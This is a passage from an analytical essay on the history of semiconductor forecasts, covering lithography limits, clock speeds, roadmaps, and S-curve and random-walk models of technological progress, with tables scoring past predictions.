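| Limit predicted at that time | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| With larger lenses and shallower focus | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| With better resists and process control | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
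| Immersion lithography | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The limit falls sixfold between the second and fourth rows, while the wavelength, which experts had regarded as the real barrier, stays the same. Henderson argues that after years of steady refinement, people took their knowledge about lenses, resists and customers for granted, and then mistook the performance of the day for an absolute limit.

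By 1994 experts had settled on a new limit of about 0.2 µm. Henderson wrote that, at the pace at the time, this meant optical tools at the leading edge would be replaced within three or four years. This limit also proved wrong. Immersion lithography puts water between the lens and the wafer, which permits numerical apertures above 1. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) describes other improvements, such as masks that shift the phase of the light and mask patterns distorted in advance to cancel errors in the image. Together with angled illumination, these had halved the smallest feature size that could be printed. The article also lists immersion and a move to 157-nanometre light as possible next steps. Immersion succeeded, but the industry gave up on 157-nanometre light.

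Single-exposure printing does have a physical limit. For closely spaced lines, k₁ cannot go below 0.25, and the aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of water, about 1.44. With 193-nanometre light, this gives a minimum of 34 nanometres. Chipmakers got below it by using several exposures to make one pattern, at a higher cost per wafer. Flagello, in *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, a talk abstract from Nikon's American research arm, reports immersion tools printing features at a twentieth of the wavelength, or roughly 10 nanometres, in volume production. A thin line is easier to make than a dense array of thin lines, so this does not mean that density rose by the square of 20 from the 1994 limit, but that limit was still wrong by a wide margin.

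### The successors that engineers expected

Optical lithography's rivals had better resolution from the start. Pease (2005) notes in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* that a focused electron beam had drawn lines under 100 nanometres wide by 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature by 1963. Several chipmakers began programmes in electron-beam and X-ray lithography in the 1970s and 1980s. IBM alone put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography, according to Henderson. A trade magazine called the technology "Optical's Heir" in 1982.

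Neither technology displaced optical tools in mainstream production. Both were notably slower, and their yields were no better. Speed matters because chipmakers are in effect paying for the wafer area a tool can process. According to Semiconductor Digest, an optical tool cost $500,000 in 1980 and could process 40 four-inch wafers an hour. Its successor in 2003 cost over $10 million and could process 90 twelve-inch wafers an hour, so price and hourly wafer area had both risen about 20-fold.

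X-ray lithography also needed new masks, because X-rays pass through ordinary ones. An X-ray mask had to be the same size as the finished circuit, whereas an optical mask could be five times larger. The first X-ray aligners aimed at details of 1 to 1.5 µm, but by 1994 they would have had to reach about 0.1 µm to be worth buying. *Limits of Lithography*, a 2001 Bell Labs paper, gives the general reason: improving the existing technology a little had always been cheaper than replacing it. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor later used this industry's history to develop a broader account of how new technologies replace old ones.

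Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography succeeded, but more than ten years later than predicted. Flagello recalls forecasts that it would be in volume production for the 45-nanometre generation, which Intel began selling in 2007. In 2016 he still thought its value was questionable. Samsung and TSMC, the big contract manufacturers, started using it in volume in 2018 and 2019.

Pease was partly right. He saw no prospect of another technology displacing optical lithography in mainstream chipmaking within a decade, and none did. He also expected that heavy computation could stretch optical tools to 10-nanometre features, so Flagello was a little unfair to say of that achievement, "Nobody predicted this". But Pease thought it irrational to keep working on EUV, because he believed a new technology had to be ten times better than the old one to displace it. At its usual wavelength of 13.5 nanometres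 and numerical aperture of 0.33, EUV has only about 3.5 times the resolution of immersion lithography at the same k₁. That was enough for the finest layers, where one EUV exposure could replace several optical ones. Optical tools still print most of the other layers.

Pease described EUV as a form of X-ray lithography. If it is, the 1970s forecasts of X-ray lithography came true about forty years late. EUV is more often considered a separate technology, and by that definition the forecasts never came true.

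### Clock speed

Forecasts of clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, were wrong in the opposite direction. In 1989 Intel extrapolated from twenty years of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at more than 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4, released in 2000, had 42 million transistors and ran at up to 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), about six times the predicted speed. Gelsinger, an Intel executive who helped write the forecast, admitted that it had been too conservative. Clock speed had risen 50-fold in a decade, because better manufacturing raised it 13-fold and redesign raised it another 4-fold.

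He then predicted 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. Others expected similar growth. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*, written around the launch of the Pentium 4, called 8 to 10 GHz realistic within five years. According to TechSpot, Intel unveiled a design called Tejas in early 2003 with a target of at least 7 GHz, but soon delayed and later cancelled it.

Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (October 2004) relayed reports that Intel had abandoned a planned 4 GHz Pentium. Intel's managers were already promoting a different approach, and in Intel's *Keynote Transcript* from that September, a speaker described "pervasive parallelism through dual-core and multi-core processors" as a turning point for the industry. Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor that November, but ten years later standard commercial processors had still not doubled that speed, according to Semiconductor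 Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014).

The cause was heat, once the voltage of transistors could no longer fall as they shrank. Intel's engineers had expected this. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who ran the company's microprocessor research, showed a chart comparing the power density of its chips with that of a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle. Gelsinger calculated in his paper that the existing trends would lead to power levels "prohibitively large for any practical application". He also cited Pollack's finding that a new processor design gave about 1.4 times the performance for twice the area. Two processors on one chip would do better than that on suitable work, and Gelsinger recommended them, along with special-purpose circuits. This was good advice, but a page later he predicted speeds of 20 to 30 GHz without explaining how anyone would cool such a chip.

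His other figure for 2010, a billion transistors on a chip, was correct.

### The 2015 roadmap and the cost of transistors

From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published forecasts in roadmaps with targets about 15 years ahead. The 1994 edition forecast 70-nanometre features and 64-gigabit memory chips for 2010. Chipmakers reached 65 nanometres around 2006, but memory chips in 2010 held only about 4 gigabits. Semiconductor Digest had noted in 2003 that the market for very large memory chips lagged behind the ability to make them.

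The 2015 edition became famous for predicting that transistors would stop shrinking. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reported that this would happen by 2021, because further shrinking would not be economical. SemiWiki reproduced the chart behind the story, which shows gate length levelling off that year, and noted that the 2013 edition had been more optimistic. The roadmap itself was less definite than the headlines, since its chapter on logic chips still refers to gates shorter than 10 nanometres between 2023 and 2030. Its successor, IRDS's *More Moore* (2016), forecast that traditional scaling would continue until about 2024 and that channel lengths would settle near 12 nanometres, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*.

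How well these forecasts did depends on which dimension one measures. The names of chip generations don't match physical sizes. SemiWiki, for example, put the gates in "14-nanometre" phones at about 34 nanometres. A better measure is the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, which is about 48 nanometres in today's "2-nanometre" generation. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chipmakers, expects a pitch of 42 nanometres around 2030 and no further reduction until about 2038, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. So scaling is levelling off, but up to a decade later than the 2015 chart implied. Semiconductor Digest has since described working Intel research transistors with 6-nanometre gates, so the levelling-off isn't a hard physical limit.

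Density can still rise after gate pitch stops shrinking, because designers can make the standard blocks of logic shorter and stack transistors on top of each other. Gate pitch multiplied by block height gives a rough measure of area. On imec's figures, this falls from about 6,300 square nanometres now to 1,950 in 2038, a 3.25-fold gain in density over about twelve years, or a doubling every seven years. At Moore's two-year pace, the gain would be 64-fold. People can disagree about whether to call this the end of Moore's law, but the slowdown is very large.

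The roadmap's forecast was too optimistic about the next kind of transistor, in which the gate wraps all the way around the channel. HPCwire reported that these transistors were expected in about 2019. Samsung first shipped chips with them in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed around 2025.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in September 2022 that "Moore's Law's dead," according to Video Games Chronicle's *Declining GPU prices are a thing 'of the past', says Nvidia CEO*. He meant that chips would no longer deliver the same performance at half the cost every year and a half. His evidence, quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead*, was that Nvidia's latest change of manufacturing process had brought a gain of about 15 percent and raised costs by more than that. Huang was defending the prices of new graphics cards at the time, so he had a commercial interest in making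 this claim.

Huang's figures may well be right for that one process change, but his claim looks weak so far as a forecast of price-performance. Halving the cost every 18 months means price-performance grows 1.59-fold a year, and Epoch AI's long-run figure for AI hardware is 1.49-fold. Price-performance for AI chips has therefore improved at close to the rate of the trend that Huang declared over, with much of the improvement coming from chip design.

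### Scoring the record

| Year | Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Hoeneisen and Mead | Transistor size | Channels no shorter than 0.24–0.41 µm | Wrong: below 0.1 µm by 2006 |
| 1972 | Hoeneisen and Mead | Power | Heat will limit ordinary non-CMOS circuits | Right |
| 1975 | Moore | Components per chip | Doubling slows to every two years by about 1980 | Right about the rate, but the slowdown came at once |
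| 1977 | Experts cited by Henderson | Optical resolution | Limit of 1.44 µm | Wrong |
| 1989 | Intel, cited by Gelsinger | Clock speed | Over 250 MHz in 2000 | Too low by a factor of six |
| 1994 | Experts cited by Henderson | Optical resolution | Limit of 0.2 µm | Wrong: about 0.04 µm in one exposure |
| 1994 | Roadmap cited by Semiconductor Digest | Feature size | 70 nm in 2010 | Too cautious by about four years |
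| 1999 | Packan, cited by The Register | Transistor size | Too few atoms for designers to control | Real problem, largely avoided |
| 1999 | Pollack, cited by Semiconductor Engineering | Power density | Heading for extreme levels | Right |
| 2001 | Gelsinger | Clock speed | 20–30 GHz in 2010 | Wrong: Intel stayed near 4 GHz |
| 2001 | Gelsinger | Components per chip | A billion transistors in 2010 | Right |
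| By the mid-2000s | EUV forecasts cited by Flagello | New lithography | In production at 45 nm | More than ten years late |
| 2005 | Pease | New lithography | Nothing displaces optical tools within a decade | Right |
| 2015 | ITRS chart | Transistor size | Gates stop shrinking by 2021 | Early, but right about the direction |
| 2022 | Huang, cited by Video Games Chronicle | Cost | No more halving every 18 months | Depends on the measure |

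Nine of these rows are predictions of a limit or a slowdown in silicon. Three were right, three were plainly wrong, and the other three (Packan's warning, the 2015 roadmap and Huang's claim) could be judged either way.

Forecasts of continued progress did no better. Of the five in the table, only the forecast of a billion transistors was right. Another was nearly right. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations*, a 1988 Bell Labs paper, extended a 13 percent annual reduction in feature size to reach 0.5 µm in the early 1990s and 0.1 µm around 2000. The date for 0.1 µm was about three years too early. At 13 percent a year, shrinking from 0.5 to 0.1 µm takes almost twelve years, so the stated trend was more accurate than the date drawn from it.

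A different choice of rows would give a different hit rate, and people best remember the predictions that failed. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson claims a personal record of 38 to 0 on Moore's law. If those were 38 independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate of such warnings would be about 8 percent. But Hutcheson does not list them, and they can hardly be independent, since many warnings about lithography rested on the same few assumptions. More importantly, an exponential trend can end only once, and any number of false alarms can come before it does, so a long run of them is weak evidence about the next warning.

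Informed people at the time could not reliably pick out the good forecasts. Moore describes a 1964 panel of semiconductor executives. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year within about a decade, which Moore thought very perceptive. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, which Moore and his colleagues thought ridiculous. Knowles was right, and Haggerty's figure was far too low.

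Predictions of "the end" are also hard to score because forecasters rarely define it. Hutcheson's test in 1996 was a permanent rise in the cost per bit of memory, which is different from gate lengths no longer shrinking or clock speeds no longer rising. Some warnings make no testable prediction. In the talk *Lithography and the future of Moore's law* (Moore, 1995), Moore left his audience to judge the future and said only that staying on the same slope "doesn't get any easier".

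The roadmaps are also hard to judge as predictions, because they were meant to change the outcome. According to SpaceNews, they marked challenges without a known solution in red, and engineers spoke of a "red brick wall" where many red blocks appeared together. The red blocks showed researchers where work was needed. If researchers then solved a problem, the roadmap had succeeded, so it makes little sense to count that block as a failed prediction.

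Forecasters still need to take limits seriously. Clock speed had grown for decades and respected engineers expected it to keep growing, but the growth stopped within about a year. In the table, the warnings that came true were mostly about heat, and those that failed were mostly about size. With so few cases this could be chance, but there is a plausible explanation. A limit on size usually depended on several parts that engineers could improve or replace, such as a lens, a resist or an insulator. The limit on power came from the voltage that any ordinary transistor needs to switch cleanly, and nobody has found a way to avoid that requirement in mass production. Forecasters assessing a new claim that scaling will end can ask how many replaceable parts the supposed limit depends on.

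A forecast's accuracy also depends on which quantity the limit affects. Extrapolating clock speed from 2001 to 2010 would have overestimated it by a factor of five or more, but extrapolating transistor counts would have been about right. The cost of computation also kept falling at its old pace until the mid-2010s.

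## Whether S-curve models predict technological succession

A forecaster can accept that progress in silicon will slow and still expect compute to keep growing if a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. This succession model would explain how so many warnings could be right about the limits of one device and wrong about computing as a whole, but it is harder to use for forecasting.

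### The logistic curve and the claim about succession

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

performance = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

Here K is the ceiling on performance, r is the initial growth rate and τ is the date at which performance reaches half of K. The growth rate is r × (1 − performance/K), so a technology at 10 percent of its ceiling still grows at 90 percent of its initial rate. Performance takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling.

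Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, made the S-curve popular among managers with his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). On this curve, engineers get little improvement for their effort while a technology is new, much more once they understand it, and little again as it nears its limits. According to Adner and Kapoor's summary in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Foster expected the threat to an old technology to become serious once the new one leaves its slow early stage, and customers to switch when the new one's performance passes the old one's, where the two curves cross.

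Foster's curve plots performance against research effort, whereas most charts of computing plot it against time. If an industry keeps increasing its research spending, performance can grow exponentially at a steady rate even while each extra dollar buys less improvement.

Predicting continued growth from S-curves requires several assumptions. Each technology must slow down as it nears a ceiling, and another with a higher ceiling must exist. The new technology must catch up with the old one at about the time the old one flattens. Successors must also keep arriving about as often as before, with gains about as large.

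The forecast depends mostly on the last assumption. If every new technology has ten times the ceiling of the one before and arrives ten years later, overall performance grows 1.26-fold a year. If successors arrive every 15 years instead, it grows 1.17-fold. The growth rate within each curve doesn't affect these results, as long as it is higher than the overall rate. Measuring how fast today's chips improve is therefore little help in predicting how fast a succession of technologies would improve.

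### Kurzweil's five paradigms

The best-known application of this idea to computing is by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy, using "49 famous calculators and computers" from the twentieth century. He sorted them into five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, and a "paradigm shift" to the next keeps overall growth exponential. He also found that growth had accelerated, from doubling every three years before 1950 to doubling every year by 2001.

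Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits were the obvious sixth paradigm. Others have adopted the general picture without his larger claims. *The real cost of sequencing*, a 2016 paper on genomics, describes Moore's law and similar trends as several S-curves added together.

One objection is that Kurzweil chose his paradigms after seeing the data. He gives no rule that makes the integrated circuit a new paradigm but not the microprocessor or the move from bipolar transistors to CMOS. Almost any long rise can be cut into S-curves, and each extra cut adds another apparent succession. His chart also leaves out technologies that people expected to take over but never did, because it relies on famous computers, which are mostly ones that worked.

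Kurzweil's account of the timing is also doubtful. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he says that transistors came along when engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further. But the transistor was already four years old when the first commercial tube computers appeared, so computer makers did not have to wait for a successor. This fortunate timing is weak evidence that a successor appears when an old technology reaches its limits.

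Kurzweil published a formula, so his forecast can be checked. For 2025 it gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips at the end of that year imply about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second at 16 bits for the same amount, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ after adjusting for inflation since 2001. The forecast was about 300 times too high, or about 80 times too high if 4-bit operations are counted instead. The comparison is rough because gaming cards offer more operations per dollar than data-centre chips, and Kurzweil's "calculations" don't correspond exactly to operations on a chip.

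The error looks much smaller when measured in time. His curve passed the actual 2025 level between 2017 and 2019, so after 24 years progress was six to eight years behind his forecast. He was right that the price of computing would keep falling quickly. The error came from his assumption that the improvement would accelerate. By 2025, his curve required price-performance to more than double every year, while Epoch AI's long-run figure for AI hardware is a 1.49-fold increase per year.

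### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

An S-curve forecast for a single technology depends on the technology's performance ceiling, but data from the early years contain very little information about that ceiling. For example, two technologies could both start at a performance of 1 and grow by 42 percent a year at first (r = 0.35), even if one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 100,000.

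| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.73 | 5.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 32.1 | 33.1 | 1.03 |
| 15 | 160 | 190 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 523 | 1,085 | 2.07 |
| 30 | 973 | 26,600 | 27 |

After ten years the two curves differ by 3 percent, and by year 30 they differ 27-fold. Real hardware data, including Nordhaus's, are far too noisy to reveal a 3 percent difference, so a statistical fit to the first ten years could not rule out either ceiling, or an exponential with no ceiling.

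The fit improves only as the technology approaches half its ceiling, which for the lower curve happens just before year 20. By then growth has slowed enough that a forecaster can see it with little need for a model. The slowdown might still be a pause rather than the final approach to the ceiling.

Forecasters can instead try to estimate the ceiling from physics or from the experience of other technologies. However, engineers who calculated physical limits for lithography mostly found the limits of the design then in use, and using the experience of other technologies works only if technologies resemble one another.

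### Steps and waits

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced the performance of 14 technologies in four markets to test whether technologies follow S-curves. They typically found long flat periods broken by sudden steps, rather than a single S-curve. A forecaster could easily have mistaken one of those flat periods for the top of the curve.

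In a later working paper, Sood and Tellis give an example from lighting. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which kept improving. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in front. In computer monitors, liquid-crystal displays first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001. Foster's rule that customers switch where the curves cross is hard to apply to monitors, because their curves crossed three times.

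Some of the flatness comes from how researchers collect such data. They record the best product on sale each year, so the record stays flat until a better one is launched, even if laboratory results improve steadily. This can explain flat periods of a year or two, but not one of 20 years.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned the observation into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. It predicts how long a technology's performance will stay flat and how large the next step will be. Each prediction combines the technology's own past steps and waits with those of other technologies, giving more weight to its own history as that history gets longer. For a new technology with no history, the prediction is based entirely on the others.

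The data covered 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, monitors, printers, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. Sood and colleagues withheld the last five years, 2005 to 2009, fitted each model to the earlier data and compared its predictions with what happened. They ran the test with and without covariates such as a technology's year of introduction, number of competitors and number of previous steps. The table shows the median error in the logarithm of performance for the main models.

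| Model | Shape | Error without covariates | Error with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Irregular steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | Constant growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

An error of 0.20 means that the prediction was typically off by a factor of about 1.22. The factor was about 1.27 for assuming no change, 1.31 for the logistic curve and 1.57 for the exponential. Without covariates, Step And Wait was therefore only slightly better than assuming that nothing would improve for five years, and the logistic curve was slightly worse than that assumption.

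Pooling data also helped the logistic model. Sood and colleagues explain in their appendix that they fitted the curves for all the technologies together, so that data from the others could inform the curve for a technology with little data. Fitting each technology separately generally gave larger errors.

Step And Wait has a clearer lead with covariates, but the lead depends on how error is measured. Sood and colleagues also report error as a percentage of the performance level. On that measure, Step And Wait had an error of 0.07 with covariates, the same as the logistic and exponential models, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.06.

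The model had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 10 of the 25 technologies. On five of those ten, including arc-discharge lamps and copper cable, its error rounded to 0.00, which almost certainly means that the technology did not improve and the model predicted no improvement. It did badly on several technologies that improved quickly. For LED lighting its error was 1.39, a factor of four, which was about as bad as the exponential model's 1.32. The test is therefore good evidence that technologies often stall for five years, but much weaker evidence that anyone can predict the size and date of the next jump.

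It is also unclear how far these results apply to AI chips. The sample included computer memory but no processor logic. Nearly all of the technologies improved more slowly than Moore's law, and only wireless and fibre-optic data transfer came close to it or exceeded it. Assuming no change would give very poor forecasts for processors, whose performance has rarely gone five years without improving. The test also examined each technology separately, so it did not show whether the best performance in a market, across all technologies, followed a smooth trend, as the succession model predicts.

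### Why some successors take over quickly

The lithography industry allows a more direct test of succession. Adner and Kapoor studied ten cases between 1972 and 2009 in which a new generation of lithography tools challenged the leading one. From its first commercial sale, each new generation could print finer detail, which customers wanted. Four of the ten took over within five years, three took seven to eleven years, and three never took over, whereas on Foster's account all ten should have done so promptly.

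Adner and Kapoor explain the differences with two factors, whether the new tool's complements are ready and how much the old technology can still improve. Complements are the other products customers need to use the tool. In lithography, these are the mask that carries the circuit pattern and the light-sensitive resist. Together, the two factors give four regimes.

| Complements for the new tool | Old tool's room to improve | Expected pace | Transitions, with years to dominance |
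|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Little | Fastest | Contact to proximity printing (2); proximity to projection (2); projection to G-line (5); dry 193 nm to immersion (4) |
| Ready | Much | Intermediate | G-line to I-line (7) |
| Missing | Little | Slow, then sudden | Projection to electron beam (never); projection to X-ray (never) |
| Missing | Much | Slowest | I-line to 248 nm (11); 248 nm to 193 nm (11); 193 nm to 157 nm (never) |

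G-line and I-line tools used light from mercury lamps at 436 and 365 nanometres, and the later generations used lasers with shorter wavelengths. Years to dominance run from the first sale to the year the new tool outsold the old one.

Both factors affected the move from I-line to 248-nanometre light. Toolmakers sold the first 248-nanometre machines in 1988, but existing resists did not absorb enough of the new light to react properly, so chemists had to develop a new kind. The number of conference papers on the subject peaked in 1994, and tool sales rose sharply as it fell. Meanwhile, improved masks allowed I-line tools to print details of 350 nanometres instead of 500, so the new machines had to outperform better I-line tools than those they had been designed to replace.

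The next transition suggests that the curves of competing technologies depend on each other. Under the industry's 1991 roadmap, 248-nanometre tools would reach their limit in 1996, when they could print 250-nanometre details, and 193-nanometre tools would then take over. When the 193-nanometre tools ran late, chipmakers and their suppliers moved research money back to the old technology, which was printing 130-nanometre details by 2001. A forecaster who fitted each curve separately would have missed that the old technology kept improving partly because the new one was late.

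The four transitions in the top row were the four fastest of the ten, which would have had a 1 in 210 chance of happening if the regimes had nothing to do with the pace of replacement. But Adner and Kapoor measured the old technology's room to improve by how much it did improve after the new one went on sale. A technology that keeps its market for eleven years has eleven years in which to improve, so slow replacement may itself have produced the "room". They acknowledge that they measured improvement achieved rather than potential, and they rely on industry experts, who agreed about where the bottlenecks had been but already knew how each transition had ended.

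One of the four predictions was that electron-beam and X-ray tools would take over suddenly once their complements were ready. That never happened, and G-line tools replaced projection instead. The intermediate regime has only one case. Adner and Kapoor say only that their predictions of the pace of substitution are better than those a forecaster would make by ignoring complements, not that they are accurate.

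I think the part about complements is the more useful for forecasting, because missing complements are often visible in advance.

In 1988, anyone in the industry could see that the new resist did not work yet, but nobody could have predicted when it would. It is therefore easier to predict that a successor will not take over in the next few years than to predict when it will.

Conditions in lithography also favour succession. All ten cases changed the manufacturing process but kept the same customers, measure of performance and silicon wafers. A change of substrate would need new complements of nearly every kind, including factories, design software and programs.

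### Disk drives

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School found two further problems with S-curves in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), which examined the history of disk drive components such as the heads that read and write data. The components' improvement followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels for different companies. Some manufacturers got far more performance from an old component than rivals that had already given up on it. Christensen suggested that a forecast that a technology was mature could itself stall progress, because companies that believe the forecast stop investing. Companies that switched early to new components gained no clear advantage.

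Christensen's better-known work, *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), deals with successors that start out worse. Around 1980, new 8-inch disk drives held 10 to 40 megabytes, but mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400. Makers of smaller computers bought the drives because they were compact. The drives improved until they held enough for mainframes too, and then displaced the larger 14-inch drives. Customers who already have enough of one kind of performance may switch before the curves cross, to get something else they value.

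A successor to silicon logic could start and mature in a market that values, say, low power over speed. It might then take over while still behind on the measure being forecast, as CMOS did in IBM's mainframes, and the trend would dip. However, Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021) conclude in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* that a new technology does not always disrupt the market it enters, and that the old one can coexist with it for a long time.

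### Growth pulses in Intel's chips

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, applied S-curves to the transistor density of silicon chips. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the Fairchild or Intel chip with the most transistors per square millimetre. They used density rather than transistor count because a chip can also gain transistors by getting bigger. They compared three models of the data: two exponentials joined at a break, two logistic curves added together, and six logistic curves.

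The exponentials had doubling times of 17 and 33 months, but they fitted poorly, and every chip after 1999 was denser than they implied. Two logistic curves scored better on a statistical measure that penalises extra parameters, and six scored better still. In the six-curve model, density rose at least tenfold in about six years during each pulse, then hardly changed for at least three years before the next one began.

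This is reasonable evidence that density grew unevenly, but the number of pulses is less certain. Burg and Ausubel found them with an algorithm that searched for a steep rise followed by several flat years and favored flat periods. Their six logistic curves also have 18 parameters, fitted to at most 55 yearly values. The same chips can yield two S-curves or six, and Kurzweil counted them all as part of one. The number of successful past successions available to a forecaster therefore depends on the method used to count them.

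A good fit to past pulses also does little to predict the next one. Burg and Ausubel's third pulse was nearly complete by 1984, with a ceiling of about 2,800 transistors per square millimetre. Anyone who had fitted the first three pulses then would have had no reason within the model to expect a fourth, yet by 2013 density was approaching 10 million, about 3,500 times higher. That figure is the ceiling of the sixth pulse, and it has since been exceeded. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. The forecaster has to add each new curve by hand and choose its date and height by judging the technology, because they can't be derived from the earlier curves.

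Burg and Ausubel tried to forecast the later pulses by fitting one large S-curve through the midpoints of the six small ones. They concluded that density may level off after "one or possibly two more pulses", and the H100 is consistent with one more pulse. But they call this step speculative, and it again requires estimating an unknown ceiling, this time from only six data points. Even if they are right, their result applies only to silicon transistors and doesn't predict whether a replacement will be ready.

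## How large the errors of trend extrapolation are

If forecasters can't tell from early data where a curve will flatten, they can instead extend the recent trend and attach an error range. The range is useful only if someone has checked it against many past forecasts. Two researchers have done this for technology costs.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

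log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology getting cheaper. The shock is random, with mean zero and standard deviation K. With natural logarithms, a drift of −0.50 means cost typically falls by 39 percent a year. If K is 0.24, a typical shock puts the cost about 27 percent above or 21 percent below what the drift alone would give.

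The more traditional method fits a straight line to the logarithms of cost and treats each year's deviation as temporary, so after a stall it predicts that costs will return to the line. A random walk treats shocks as permanent and predicts that progress will resume from wherever it stopped. The two methods therefore give different forecasts after a difficult hardware transition. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

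To forecast τ years ahead, they estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes and extend it from the latest cost. The error in the logarithm then has this variance:

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, whose variances add up year by year. The second comes from estimating the drift. The estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so it has a variance of K²/m. Forecasting τ years ahead multiplies any error in the estimate by τ, and so multiplies its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, most of the variance comes from error in the estimated drift.

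### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For each year in the records of the other 53, they estimated the drift and K from the five latest yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year on record. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Many of the forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. To allow for this, they compared the real errors with those from many simulated data sets of the same shape.

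The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In their extended model, each year's change also includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every horizon.

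However, they chose 0.63 because it produced that match. Their estimates of θ for each technology averaged only 0.25, which their test of the error distribution rejected. The higher value may therefore be compensating for something else, such as drifts that change over time.

At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although the bias was not statistically detectable up to 11 years ahead. The errors also shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data from 4 to 16 years, roughly as expected if each technology's drift is constant. If trends had often changed, the older data would have been misleading and longer windows would have helped less.

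The sample is not ideal for judging computer hardware, because 39 of its 53 technologies are chemicals or metals and only four are hardware: transistors, DRAM memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. Technologies with longer records also contribute far more forecasts. By Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts are for American milk, which has a 79-year record, and about 7 percent are for transistors. They report that weighting the technologies equally made no qualitative difference. Only nine of the series are long enough to test a 20-year forecast.

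Some evidence on longer horizons comes from economics. Lunsford and West (2024) tested six forecasting models on ten macroeconomic variables from many countries. A random walk model gave reasonably accurate error ranges at 10 and 25 years for variables that wander without returning to a fixed level. No model gave accurate ranges at 50 years.

These tests check whether the error ranges are the right size, not whether the forecasts are close to the actual values. Sood and colleagues measured how close the forecasts were in their Step And Wait test. The exponential trend did badly, but their sample also kept technologies that had stalled.

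### A forecast for transistors

From 38 years of data on transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Suppose a forecaster gets the same estimates from 20 yearly changes and forecasts ten years ahead. The median forecast is that cost falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The variance is 0.24² × (10 + 100/20), or 0.864, so the standard deviation is 0.93.

Because the forecaster has also estimated K, the errors follow a Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than a normal one. The 90 percent range extends 1.73 standard deviations, or a factor of five, on each side of the forecast, so costs could fall anywhere from 30-fold to 740-fold. At this drift, costs take about three years to fall by a factor of five, so they would probably reach the forecast level within about three years of the expected date.

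With autocorrelation, the variance becomes:

variance = K² × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

For long records and horizons, a θ of 0.63 nearly doubles the variance. The range in the transistor example widens to a factor of 8.6 in either direction, which means a fall of between 17-fold and 1,280-fold. The table applies the formulas to other horizons and record lengths.

| Years ahead | Yearly changes used | θ | Median fall in cost | 90% range, either way |
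|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 150-fold | Factor of 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.63 | 150-fold | Factor of 8.6 |
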